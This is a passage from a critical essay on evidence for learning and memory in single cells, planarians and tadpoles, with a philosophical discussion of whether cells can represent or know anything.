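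These replies show that the stirring result doesn't refute Gelber, but they don't show that she was right, because leftover bacteria would explain the result at least as well. Gershman and colleagues conclude that she "convincingly demonstrated" Pavlovian conditioning. That seems too strong, because neither of her first two experiments included paramecia that met the wire and the bacteria separately. The quickest way to settle the argument would be to move trained paramecia into fresh water before the test, and put untrained ones into the water where the training took place. The trained cells should cling to the wire if Gelber was right, and the untrained ones should if Jensen was.

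Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, describe a less famous but better controlled experiment. They tested one *Paramecium* at a time, pairing a vibration from a loudspeaker with an electric shock that made the cell jerk backwards and spin. The vibration alone did not do this at first, but over repeated trials the cells increasingly responded during the vibration, before the shock arrived. Cells that received vibrations and shocks at the same intervals but never together showed no sustained increase, and other controls with random timing showed no learning either. The learned response could last 24 hours.

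This rules out simple sensitisation, and leftover food can't explain the result because the training used shocks instead of food. The result is the strongest evidence for associative learning in *Paramecium*. But other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, and changes in the water's chemistry could explain some of them. A modern replication with video recording and automatic scoring would be much more useful than further argument about Gelber.

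In the 2026 preprint *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*, Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman studied the question in *Stentor*. They gave the cells a weak tap, which few cells normally respond to, then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells were contracting in response to the weak tap after ten pairs, but this response faded as the pairs continued.

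Sensitisation followed by habituation could produce the same rise and fall. Refractor doesn't mention an unpaired group, and without one we can't tell from the curve whether the cells had linked the two taps. Replacing the weak tap with a different kind of stimulus, such as light, would also help, since two taps presumably act on the same receptors and a change in those receptors could affect the response to both.

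If the result survives an unpaired control, an even more interesting test would be to vary the one-second delay. Some cells would always receive the strong tap after one second and others after three. If each group comes to contract just before the strong tap is due, the cells must be storing something about the interval. That would be a good candidate for stored content because it could be wrong. If an experimenter changed the delay without warning, the cells would contract at the wrong moment.

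### Four short pulses or one long one

People usually remember more if they spread out their study sessions than if they cram. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Kukushkin and colleagues looked for a similar effect in human cells in a dish. One cell line came from an embryonic kidney and the other from a tumour of nerve tissue. The researchers had given both a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that glows, attached to a genetic switch controlled by CREB, a protein that neurons need to form long-term memories.

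The "lessons" were pulses of two chemicals that set off signalling pathways inside the cell. Some cells received four three-minute pulses, spread out in time, and others received one twelve-minute pulse. The total exposure was equal, but the spaced pulses produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow. They also kept CREB and another signalling protein, ERK, active for longer. Blocking either protein removed the advantage of spacing.

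The equal exposure is a good control because it means the cells weren't just adding up how much of the chemical they had received. But the glow, which Kukushkin and colleagues themselves call a proxy for memory, shows only that the cells had switched on a gene that the researchers had put there. It doesn't show that a kidney cell did anything differently afterwards. A cell with a slow chemical reaction that needs time to reset between pulses would give the same result.

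Kukushkin's experiment would be more convincing as evidence of memory if the spaced pulses changed how the cells responded to something later. Daniel Koshland's experiments with PC12 cells, a line from a rat's adrenal tumour, came closer to this around 1990. As part of their normal function, those cells release the signalling chemical noradrenaline in response to pulses of stimulation, and they released less with each repetition. Kukushkin's experiment is more useful for what it suggests about brains, which is that part of the benefit of spacing may come from the chemistry inside individual cells, before any circuit is involved.

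### Worms that regrew their heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. They also have brains of 10,000 to 12,000 neurons, so researchers can train a planarian, cut off its head, and test it after it grows a new one.

In 2013, Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin kept one group of planarian worms for ten days in dishes with a rough floor and another group in smooth dishes, feeding both. Then they put liver under a light in the middle of a rough dish, and a computer tracked how long each worm took to start eating. Planarians avoid light and open spaces, so a worm has to overcome some reluctance to reach the liver. Worms familiar with the rough floor started eating sooner, and they still did after two weeks, about as long as a planarian needs to regrow its head.

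The researchers then cut off the heads of worms from both groups and let the heads regrow. The worms that had experienced the rough floor weren't clearly faster at first, but one short feeding session in the rough dish sped them up more than it did the other worms. Shomrat and Levin concluded that some trace of the earlier experience had survived outside the brain.

A decapitated planarian still has part of its nervous system. It loses its brain but keeps the nerve cords that run down its body, and these could store the trace. We also don't know how specific the trace is. Ten days on a rough floor might have changed the worms' skin or muscles, or made them less easily disturbed, and a worm could be calmer on rough surfaces without remembering any particular place. One could test this by teaching some worms that food comes with one texture and not another, and teaching others the reverse.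 If the regrown worms in each group still preferred the texture they had learned before decapitation, a general change in the body couldn't explain their opposite preferences.

Recent work with planarians gives another reason for caution. Claims about memory in headless worms go back to McConnell's work in the 1950s and 1960s, which started from experiments that paired light with electric shock. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, repeated these experiments as closely as they could and failed to condition the worms. They followed a 1967 protocol that had a good control for sensitisation, and they included descendants of a worm they found in the river at Ann Arbor where McConnell may have collected his.

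In the original study, the number of times the worms contracted in response to the light rose by about 1.4 with each block of 25 trials. In the repeat, it changed by −0.02 per block. A newer protocol, different stimuli and a second species did not improve the result. Two trained observers gave the same score on 92 per cent of trials, but in nearly all of these neither saw a contraction. When at least one of them did, they agreed only 22 per cent of the time. An automatic analysis of the worms' shapes found no learning either.

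Kelso and colleagues can't explain why their results differ from the older literature, in which Corning and Kelly's review counted 36 successes and seven failures. Their failure doesn't refute the rough-floor experiment, which they didn't test and which used another species and computer tracking. But the early successes no longer give that experiment much support. Failed replications can also be misleading. In 1967 two researchers using the wrong species of *Stentor* failed to repeat a classic study, which had found that *Stentor roeselii* changes its behaviour as an irritation continues. Other researchers confirmed the original result with the right species in 2019.

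### Conditioning in equations

Gene regulatory networks are sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off. Biswas, Manicka, Hoel and Levin reported in 2021 that mathematical models of these networks show several kinds of memory, including Pavlovian conditioning. A stimulus can push a network into a different stable pattern of activity without adding new connections, and that pattern then affects how the network responds to later stimuli.

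Three rules are enough to see how this could work. Imagine a network with a neutral signal N, a strong signal U, a response R and a memory gene M:

1. M switches on when N and U are present together, and then keeps itself on.
2. U always switches on R.
3. N switches on R only if M is on.

At first N has no effect, but after N and U have occurred together once, N alone switches on R. If N and U only occur separately, M stays off, so the network passes the unpaired control, which many experiments lack.

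Conditioning requires so little that finding it in a model is weak evidence that cells do it. *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (2025), also from Levin's group, reports that training makes such models more integrated, by a measure other than the effective information Hoel used. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the advantage of spaced training, and *Training Ecosystems* (2026) extends the computational search for learning to ecosystems. None of this modelling work shows that a living cell has been conditioned.

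The models make predictions that a laboratory could test. A researcher could choose a real network whose model predicts conditioning, give living cells two drugs that act as N and U together, and give other cells the same drugs separately as a control. If the experiment showed conditioning, the result would be hard to dismiss, because nobody built the network for that purpose. It might also matter medically, if a harmless drug could come to trigger the effects of a toxic one.

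### What the molecules add

Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) have come the closest to finding how a single-celled organism stores a habituation memory. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, they gave *Stentor* cells drugs that stop them making new proteins. The cells habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer, even though animals need new proteins for long-term memories. Extra calcium in the water improved learning, while KN-93, a drug that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII, made habituation slower and less complete.

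CaMKII, well known from research on memory in neurons, attaches phosphate groups to other proteins when calcium levels rise. UCSF, where much of the work took place, describes the likely sequence in *Stentor*. A jolt lets calcium into the cell and activates CaMKII, which then attaches phosphate groups to proteins the cell already has. These probably include the touch receptors, which become less sensitive. Forgetting would then require new proteins, perhaps to replace the modified ones.

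The drug evidence has gaps. KN-93 also blocks a type of calcium channel, so its effect may have little to do with CaMKII. Cells that can't make proteins may be sluggish, which could look like faster habituation unless they still contract normally to the first tap and to a strong one. Animals' short-term memories don't need new proteins either, so the contrast with animals is weaker than it sounds. To confirm the proposed sequence, researchers would have to find the site that CaMKII tags and alter it. The altered cells should contract normally at first but fail to habituate.

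Rajan and colleagues found that when a habituated *Stentor* divides, its daughters stay habituated. UCSF says that the parent passes on its "knowledge", which goes beyond the finding. If the memory consists of tagged receptors spread over the whole surface of the cell, each daughter inherits some of them when the cell divides, which would explain why both stay habituated.

The parity argument already answers the objection that *Stentor* doesn't remember anything because its receptors have merely acquired phosphate groups, since neurons use CaMKII too. If anything, the mechanism strengthens the case that *Stentor* uses a lasting trace, because researchers can block or prolong it and see what happens to the behaviour.

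*Stentor*'s use of the same enzyme, CaMKII, does not show that it remembers as we do. CaMKII also helps to regulate the heartbeat, and it seems to weaken a response in *Stentor*, whereas in the best-known case in neurons it strengthens a connection. Tests developed for animals may not work on *Stentor* either. The organisers of a workshop in Edinburgh in November 2026, listed on McGivernLab's *Events* page, wrote that it "remains unresolved" whether methods developed for animals can be applied straightforwardly to microorganisms.

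The mechanism also suggests limits on what the cell could remember. If CaMKII dulls all the touch receptors equally, a habituated *Stentor* has no record of where the taps came from, and it should ignore a tap on one side as readily as on the other. If it ignored taps only on the side where it had been tapped before, the memory trace would have to be more detailed than the current account allows.

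## Whether a cell can know anything

How far UCSF stretched the word "knowledge" in applying it to a dividing *Stentor* depends on what kind of knowing one has in mind:

- Carrying information. Something inside the cell varies with something outside it, so a researcher could learn about one by measuring the other.
- Being able to do something. In this sense people know how to swim, even if they can't explain how they do it.
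- Having a belief that is true and justified. This is the traditional definition of knowing a fact. Since the 1960s most philosophers have thought it leaves something out, but few doubt that knowing a fact requires believing it.

Biologists who write that a cell "knows" something usually mean that it carries information or can use it. Barbara McClintock spoke of the knowledge a cell has of itself after describing maize cells that detect the broken ends of their chromosomes and join them. She added that a cell uses this knowledge in a "thoughtful" manner, but put that word in quotation marks.

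If knowing means carrying information or having an ability, cells know a great deal, but so do many other things. A tree's rings carry information about past summers, yet we wouldn't normally say the tree knows what the weather was like. Ability is not enough either, since people can digest food without knowing how. It is harder to say whether a cell has anything like a belief. Beliefs can be false, so one test is whether anything in a cell can be wrong.

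### Information and error

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of information in 1981. A signal carries the information that food is present only if the probability of food is 1 given the signal and the background conditions, but less than 1 given the background conditions alone. A signal that makes food 99 per cent likely doesn't carry that information.

An imitation of aspartate attracts *E. coli* but can't feed it. If 50 of 100 drops of water contain aspartate, 25 contain the mimic and 25 contain neither, the bacterium's receptor responds in 75 drops. Of those 75, 50 contain aspartate, so a response raises the probability of aspartate from a half to two-thirds. By Claude Shannon's statistical measure, which biologists often use, the receptor provides about 0.31 bits of information about aspartate, out of a possible 1. By Dretske's definition, a response carries only the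 information that the drop contains aspartate or its mimic. If someone removed the 25 drops with the mimic, the same response would carry the information that aspartate is present, though nothing inside the bacterium would have changed.

Information in Dretske's sense can't be false. If smoke carries the information that there is a fire, there is a fire. But the belief that today is sunny, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, is true or false depending on the weather. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a belief is about, and a theory of content has to explain how a state can misrepresent things.

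Dretske later tried to explain misrepresentation by appealing to functions. The function of a fuel gauge is to indicate how much petrol is in the tank. If someone fills the tank with water, the gauge reads "full" and is wrong. Dretske's natural example was bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Those in the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north, which takes them away from oxygen-rich surface water, where they don't thrive (Feser 2010). A bar magnet can send them the wrong way. If the function of the internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-free water, they are then misrepresenting where it is.

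But perhaps the function of the bacterium's magnets is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which they still do beside a bar magnet. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, points out that the field, not the oxygen, turns the magnets, so Dretske's approach seems to favour this reading. The philosopher Ruth Millikan asks instead what the organism uses the magnets' alignment for, and a bacterium benefits from getting away from oxygen rather than from knowing where north is.

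The same choice arises with the mimic:

| What the receptor's response has the function of indicating | Is the response wrong about the mimic? |
|---|---|
| Any chemical that binds the receptor | No |
| Aspartate | Yes |
| Food, as Millikan's approach suggests | Yes |

Natural selection doesn't obviously favour one row, because the three mostly occur together in the bacterium's usual surroundings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this objection using a frog that shoots out its tongue at flies. We can describe the frog's eye as detecting flies or little black things, and Fodor wrote that "Darwin doesn't care" which. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, largely agreed, but didn't think it mattered. He held that some descriptions make better sense of an animal's life than others, and that no further fact settles what a frog's state, or ultimately a person's, is really about.

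On Dennett's view, we can say the bacterium is wrong about food if that is the most useful way to describe it. This may be the best anyone can do, but it will disappoint anyone who wants to know whether the cell gets anything wrong regardless of how we describe it.

Dretske looked for an answer in learning. If an animal can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ones, its state is more plausibly about the thing itself than about any fixed list of stimuli. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) concludes that Pavlovian conditioning involves mental representation on Dretske's analysis, though it argues that the analysis misses necessary features of human mental representation. On Dretske's analysis, the paramecia that learned to react to a vibration before a shock may have represented something. There would also be a good case that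 a bacterium represented something if it learned to ignore the mimic after the mimic had repeatedly failed to provide food. None of the *E. coli* experiments described so far shows such learning.

### Fodor's crumpled shirt

Fodor explained human behaviour by mental representations. Critics objected that if he attributed them to people, he had no good reason to deny them to paramecia, and then to paper clips. He replied in a 1986 article, "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations". Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, summarises his argument, which depends on a distinction between two kinds of property.

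Fodor called properties that appear in scientific laws, such as the brightness of a light, nomic, from the Greek word for law. If a single-celled organism swims away from bright light, a law can connect the brightness to the swimming. Being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic, since crumpled shirts come in any colour and fabric and there are no laws about them as such. People can still pick them out, and Fodor thought this required representing something as a crumpled shirt. He thought paramecia, which are single-celled, respond only to nomic properties, so we need not credit them with representations.

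On this account, *E. coli* makes no mistake about the mimic. It responds to a chemical that binds its receptor, and chemical laws govern that binding. Being food seems to be a non-nomic property, like being a crumpled shirt, because sugars and amino acids have little in common chemically. One *E. coli* receptor, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's own energy production, which helps the cell find some nutrients without a separate receptor for each. But laws cover energy production too, so Fodor could say that Aer also responds to a nomic property.

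But Fodor could say this about almost anything. People recognise crumpled shirts by the light that reaches their eyes, and light is nomic, so one could describe a person as responding to a very long list of patterns of light. We could reject that description only if we already knew that the person represents shirts, which is what the test was meant to establish. Silvers calls Fodor's arguments "provocative" but thinks that counterexamples leave them inconclusive.

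Fodor's doubts about paramecia had nothing to do with their being physical. He thought that to have a belief is to stand in a computational relation to a representation in the head, and he wanted this account to be part of ordinary science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* quotes him as calling the confusion of mentalism with dualism "the original sin of the Wittgensteinian tradition".

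### Whole animals and their parts

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker belong to that tradition. In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they accused many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what only the whole can have. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists some of their targets, including Francis Crick for saying that the brain believes things and Colin Blakemore for saying that it knows things.

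Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, object because they think knowledge consists of complex abilities. An animal that knows something can act in ways that an ignorant one can't. The brain makes this possible, but the animal does the acting. A child who sees a cat run under the sofa can show what she thinks by toddling over to look, while nothing her brain does would count as looking for the cat. Bennett and Hacker conclude that saying her brain thinks the cat is there makes no sense, so the claim is not even false.

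They object to attributing to a part what only the whole does, and their objection doesn't depend on brains being mechanical. Keeping time is wholly mechanical, they say, but only the whole clock does it. Replying that people are physical too would therefore not answer the objection.

A bacterium isn't part of an animal, so the mereological objection doesn't apply to it. Similarly, Bennett and Hacker think that ascribing thought to a computer is a mistake, but not a mereological one. To object to ascribing knowledge to bacteria, they would have to rely on another of their principles, that mental words apply only to human beings and things that behave like them. They say that it makes no sense to ascribe thought to an oyster, because there is no such thing as an oyster behaving thoughtfully. Presumably they would say the same of *E. coli*. But behaviour can resemble ours to different degrees,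 and it is not obvious how much resemblance is enough for something to count as knowing a simple fact.

The neutrophil is part of an animal, so the objection seems to apply directly. But unlike a brain, it can crawl after whatever it may be looking for. A *Dictyostelium* amoeba crawls in much the same way while living alone. When food runs out, thousands of these amoebae gather into a slug that moves as one body. If a solitary amoeba could know where to find food, it would be odd for it to lose that ability merely by joining a slug. A cell's abilities therefore seem to matter more than whether it belongs to a larger body.

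Dennett thought that parts of a brain could "sort of believe" things, as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker replied that the child can say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to him, and that no part of a brain can do anything comparable. They also asked whether sort of believing something gives a part of the brain a real reason to act or only something resembling one. Their complaint is fair if "sort of" is the whole explanation. A biologist would have a better answer if they specified which abilities a cell has and which it lacks.

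### Adams and the garage door

In 2018 the philosopher Fred Adams objected to researchers who ascribe cognition to bacteria and plants. Ortin reports in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams compared plants to garage doors. Sims presents Adams's argument and replies to it in *A Continuum of Intentionality*.

Adams held that cognition requires concepts. A thought presents something in a particular way, and on his view sensing alone doesn't do this. For example, warming in a room is a rise in the average kinetic energy of its air molecules, so a person who senses one senses the other. But the person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. Adams thought that bacteria and plants process sensory information and adjust their behaviour to it, but have no states that are true or false about the world.

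Adams could easily explain why it was so hard to choose a row in the table. If nothing in the bacterium presents the mimic as food, or as aspartate, there is no fact about which it takes the mimic to be. A person who mistakes salt for sugar is different, because we can find out from what they say and do next that they wanted sugar.

Adams also argued that cognitive scientists use the word "cognition" for conceptual states, so people who apply it to bacteria are changing the subject. Sims replies that many cognitive scientists study perception and movement without mentioning concepts. One example is how a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that it stays in a steady position in view. Adams could answer that this isn't really cognition, but his argument would then be circular, because he would be using his definition to decide which research counts as cognitive science and then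 citing that research to justify the definition.

This seems right about cognitive science, though it doesn't show that a bacterium can be wrong about anything. For that, Sims offers a positive theory. "Intentionality" is the philosopher's word for aboutness, and Sims thinks it comes in degrees, from "weak" to "strong". Weak intentionality works like this:

1. One condition, A, regularly comes before another, B.
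2. The organism's ancestors evolved to respond to this pattern, or the organism has learned it.
3. When the organism detects A, it prepares for B before B arrives. This costs it something now but helps to keep it alive later.

The further ahead an organism can prepare, the further along the scale it is. Human thoughts about things that may be far away are at the strong end. Sims excludes simple reflexes because they respond only to what is already there.

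Sims cites a 2008 experiment by Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues in which *E. coli* responded to warmth by cutting back on the machinery for using oxygen before the oxygen ran out. A bacterium that enters a mammal's body gets warmer first and loses its oxygen later, in the gut. In a warm flask with plenty of air, the same preparation is a mistake. I find this a more convincing case of error than the mimic, because the response suits a loss of oxygen that hasn't happened and, in the flask, never does. Swimming towards the mimic looks more like one of the reflexes that Sims excludes, though one could also describe it as preparing for a meal.

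The slime mould *Physarum* is another of Sims's examples. In experiments that Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues also published in 2008, it slowed down during each of three regularly spaced spells of cool, dry air. When the researchers left out the next spell, some of the slime moulds still slowed down at about the time it was due. It looks as though they wrongly expected it, though Saigusa and colleagues explained the result with a model made of chemical oscillators. A child's swing also keeps returning on time after the pushing stops. Whether the slime mould expected anything depends on whether we think something as simple as carrying on in rhythm could count as an expectation.

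Sims excludes some things that only seem to anticipate. A moon slows as it approaches the furthest point of its orbit, but it has learned nothing and has no life to preserve. More controversially, he excludes a robot cell that learns which conditions follow which and acts in advance, because the robot doesn't depend on a metabolism that keeps all its parts going. That may explain why being wrong matters more to a bacterium than to a robot, but not why the robot couldn't be wrong. If it moved to avoid heat that never came, it would have made the same kind of mistake as the bacterium in the flask.

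### Literal words and lesser claims

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks biologists' psychological descriptions of simple organisms should be read literally. According to Sims, she argues that the only reasons for treating them as metaphors assume the point in dispute. In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, she draws on mathematical models, such as one psychologists use to describe a person's choice between two options as the gradual build-up of evidence towards a threshold. The same model fits the choices of fruit flies. If scientists discover that flies and people share a process, she thinks they can use the same word for it literally, and that human beings needn't set the standard for how it is used.

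A shared equation is weak evidence by itself that a word applies more widely than people had thought, though scientists do sometimes discover that one does. The marble in syrup and the integral controller followed the same equation as they returned to rest, but they differed when someone kept pushing. Figdor's argument is stronger when the organisms also respond alike to new disturbances. Even then, it supports using "decide" in the sense that the model captures, which may not involve knowing anything.

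Fulda makes the more modest claim that bacteria are agents but have no cognition. He treats biological agency as a theoretical idea, not as an analysis of the everyday word, and says that it need not involve intentionality, rationality or consciousness. On his view, bacteria pursue goals, and a goal sets a standard by which a response can be appropriate or inappropriate. We can therefore say that swimming towards the mimic is a poor way of getting food without supposing that the bacterium misrepresents anything.

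Denis Walsh, one of the philosophers behind the recent work on biological agency, holds a similar position. Sims accuses him of the same chauvinism he sees in Adams, because Walsh denies that bacteria have cognition. Sims also says that Walsh doesn't distinguish reacting to a change from preparing for one. The flask experiment shows why that distinction is worth keeping, but a defender of Walsh could accept it and still call both reacting and preparing agency without knowledge.

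Dennett called this sort of thing "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This gets it all the food, which is a good reason to do it, but the chick doesn't need to understand the reason. Natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way. He thought comprehension grows gradually out of such competences, so he saw no sharp boundary between a cell and a person. In this undemanding sense, a cell could know how to repair a chromosome without knowing that the chromosome is broken.

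This covers most of what biologists mean when they say that cells know things. It doesn't show that a cell has a little comprehension, just as gradual development doesn't show that an egg has a little of what the adult has. Fodor and Adams could agree that *E. coli* is competent, and would say that its competence is why nobody needs to suppose it knows anything.

### Why the mechanism doesn't decide it

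Researchers know nearly all the parts of the *E. coli* chemotaxis pathway, and neither Adams nor Sims needs to dispute any of them. Adams and Sims disagree about whether knowing requires concepts or only preparing for what comes next, so discovering another protein would not change either of their minds. The parity argument doesn't help resolve their disagreement either, because none of the objectors relies on the claim that physical things can't know anything.

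*Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* says that researchers don't agree on what cognition is. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests that the label may matter less than the research it guides into particular abilities. This sensible advice makes some questions easier to answer. Whether *E. coli* "knows" that its oxygen is about to run out depends on what the word requires, but an experiment can test whether it can correct itself when the oxygen doesn't run out. When Tagkopoulos and colleagues grew the bacteria in conditions where warmth no longer predicted a loss of oxygen, their descendants soon stopped reacting to warmth as if oxygen were about to run out. That change came from evolution in a population, so it doesn't show that any single bacterium can learn that warmth is no longer a reliable signal.

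## Regenerating tissue: does talk of goals help research?

Levin thinks research should also decide whether tissues have goals. In the Caltech talk, Levin says one can always tell "an atomic story about anything that happened" after the event. Levin judges a way of thinking by whether it leads people to discoveries they would otherwise have missed, and would apply this test even to vitalism.

Levin and Resnik suggest two ways to run the test. One is to count the discoveries a framework produces, which they admit takes decades. A quicker way is to compare how much an experimenter has to specify with how much the tissue then does. They cite work in which a 24-hour stimulus led to a year and a half of leg regrowth. The experimenters didn't specify where each muscle and nerve should go, and Levin and Resnik attribute the result to the cells' own problem-solving.

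A large result from a small trigger is weak evidence of problem-solving. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on a single gene in the developing legs and wings of flies, and the flies grew eyes there. The trigger came from ordinary genetics, and an eye on a wing is a poor example of tissue working towards a normal fly.

Levin's experiments on tadpoles and planarians are more relevant. He claims to have found error correction in the tadpoles and a stored target that researchers can rewrite in the planarians.

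### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

When a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws have to move. According to Levin, biologists used to think genes specified a fixed set of movements. If that were true, a tadpole that starts with misplaced organs should become a frog with misplaced organs.

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg and colleagues, working with Levin, tested this in the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis*. They disabled a proton pump in embryos, which altered the cells' voltage, acidity and gene activity and produced tadpoles with a wide range of facial defects. They then measured the shape and position of facial structures as the tadpoles grew. Some defects shrank or disappeared, and misplaced structures moved differently from normal ones.

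Measurements of the animals Levin calls "Picasso tadpoles" show that only some of their defects became normal, and that they did so before metamorphosis. This is good evidence against a fixed set of movements, but it doesn't show that a thoroughly scrambled face will always become normal. Levin goes further than these results when he says that the animals make "very normal frogs". So does his *Bioelectric networks* (2023), which describes their organs as moving along novel paths, "as needed", to produce a normal frog's face.

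On Levin's reading, the tissue stores the correct layout, compares the present one with it, and reduces the difference. He contrasts this with a textbook picture in which genes and local physics run forwards without feedback. A third possibility is feedback without a stored layout.

Three beads on a wire can be held between two posts four centimetres apart by identical springs, which join each bead to its neighbours and the outer beads to the posts. The beads rest at 1, 2 and 3 centimetres and return there when pulled out of place, though nothing in the apparatus contains a map of those positions. Facial organs could work in a similar way, since growing cartilage and muscle push and pull on each other, and cells respond to gradients of signalling molecules from their neighbours.

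We could tell the springs from the map by watching the parts that nobody moved. If springs connect the beads, holding the middle one at 2.6 centimetres shifts its neighbours to 1.3 and 3.3. If each bead instead goes to its own place on a map, the neighbours stay at 1 and 3. So a researcher could displace one organ in an otherwise normal tadpole, hold it there, and see whether its neighbours leave their normal positions. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that facial structures adjust their positions relative to nearby organs, which sounds more like the springs than the map.

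Levin adds that organs sometimes go too far and have to double back. This doesn't help his case much, because beads on springs also overshoot unless something slows them down.

The springs supply a set point in the same weak sense that *E. coli* has one, since changing a spring changes where the beads settle. But Levin makes a stronger claim, which the tadpole experiment didn't test. He says that the tissue represents the correct pattern, and that a researcher can find the representation and change it.

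### Faces that get worse

Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found a limit to the correction. They put some embryos in thioridazine, an antipsychotic, and others in ivermectin, which kills parasites. Then they moved the embryos to a drug-free solution and measured the tadpoles' faces after they had started feeding and again when their hind legs were beginning to form.

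| Feature | After thioridazine | After ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Eye shape | Abnormal, then normal | Normal, then abnormal |
| Angle of the mouth | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Angle of the ceratohyal, a large facial cartilage | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Width across the Meckel's cartilages of the lower jaw | Improved, but still abnormal | Worse in every tadpole |
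| Width across the quadrate cartilages | Improved, but still abnormal | Abnormal, then worse |

"Normal" here means only that the group no longer differed significantly from untreated tadpoles, and a statistical test can miss a small difference. Even so, the two drugs had very different results. Earlier researchers had assumed that tadpoles could begin to remodel any facial defect except a missing structure.

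Jones and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. Only the tadpoles that were correcting their faces showed slightly more activity in the genes for two enzymes that break down the material between cells, and in a hormone gene that may regulate them. The two groups also had different nerve patterns, so the nervous system may be involved.

The stored-layout theory can explain the ivermectin tadpoles in two ways. The drug may have damaged the machinery that makes corrections, or it may have changed the set point, so that the face develops towards the wrong target. The second explanation would explain why the faces got worse, but no result could count against the theory if every normal face is taken to have reached its set point and every abnormal face a different one.

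Researchers could test the idea of a set point by displacing the facial structures of ivermectin-treated tadpoles in several directions. If the faces all returned to the same abnormal arrangement, the drug would seem to have changed the set point. If each structure stayed where the researchers had put it, the drug probably broke the process that corrects their positions.

### Planarians with two heads

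A piece cut from the middle of a planarian normally grows a head at its front end and a tail at its rear. In 2010 Néstor Oviedo and colleagues, including Levin, blocked such pieces' gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. Some pieces grew a head at each end. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that the two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads when researchers cut them again in plain water.

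*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol, a common gap junction blocker, becomes undetectable within a few hours of washing the worms, so it cannot still have been acting on them. The paper also reports that octanol doesn't alter their DNA sequence, so something else about the worms had changed permanently.

The anatomy of a two-headed worm could by itself explain why a piece cut from its middle grows two heads. The tissue near both ends may carry the chemical signals of a front end, in which case the regrowth would not require any separate record of what to build.

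The most informative worms are therefore the ones that looked normal. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported that about a quarter of treated pieces grew two heads, while most of the others grew one head and one tail. When the researchers cut these normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads. The worms had ordinary anatomy, and the genes that mark heads and tails were active in the usual places, but voltage-sensitive dyes showed an altered electrical pattern. When the researchers changed the voltage back with another drug, later pieces regrew normally.

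In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the voltage pattern as a memory of what a correct worm looks like. They argue that it can't be a record of the worm's present body, because the body has one head and the pattern is that of a two-headed worm.

### Stored plan or stable state?

The rival account starts from signalling gradients. In planarians, a wound grows a tail where signalling by the Wnt family of proteins is strong and a head where it is weak. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that silencing the gene for β-catenin, which relays the Wnt signal inside cells, also produces two-headed worms. Perhaps the voltage and the Wnt signals reinforce each other, and a brief disturbance shifts the system from one stable state to another.

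A simple equation shows how such a state can outlast its cause. Let v describe the state of the tissue, and suppose that

dv/dt = v − v³

The system can rest at −1 or at 1. If something pushes it from −1 to −0.2 and lets go, it returns to −1. If the push takes it to 0.2, it moves on to 1 and stays there. Its state then depends on the earlier push, but nothing in it represents a finished worm. To explain why the normal-looking worms keep producing the same mixture of one-headed and two-headed pieces, the model would need a third resting state, from which a cut could move a piece to either of the other two.

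Both accounts can explain why the change lasts and why resetting the voltage reverses it. But Chis-Ciure and Levin say the pattern specifies how many heads the worm should make after an injury, whereas on the gradient account it specifies only what to grow at each wound. To test this, researchers could take a worm with the altered pattern, cut out its middle, and split one end of the piece lengthwise so that it has three tips. If the pattern stores a total of two, the piece should grow two heads, while under a local rule some pieces should grow three.

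In an old classroom demonstration, students split an ordinary planarian's head down the middle and keep the halves from healing together. Each half grows into a complete head, and the worm keeps both. This counts against the idea that the tissue stores a target of one head, although it could still store a rule about what to grow at a front-facing wound.

Calling the voltage pattern a set point raises another difficulty. If someone turns up a thermostat in a cold room, the heating comes on. A one-headed worm with a two-headed pattern has one head fewer than its supposed set point, but it doesn't grow another until somebody cuts it. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that the worm recalls the pattern only when it is injured. The pattern would then be less like a thermostat setting and more like a repair manual, which people use only when something breaks.

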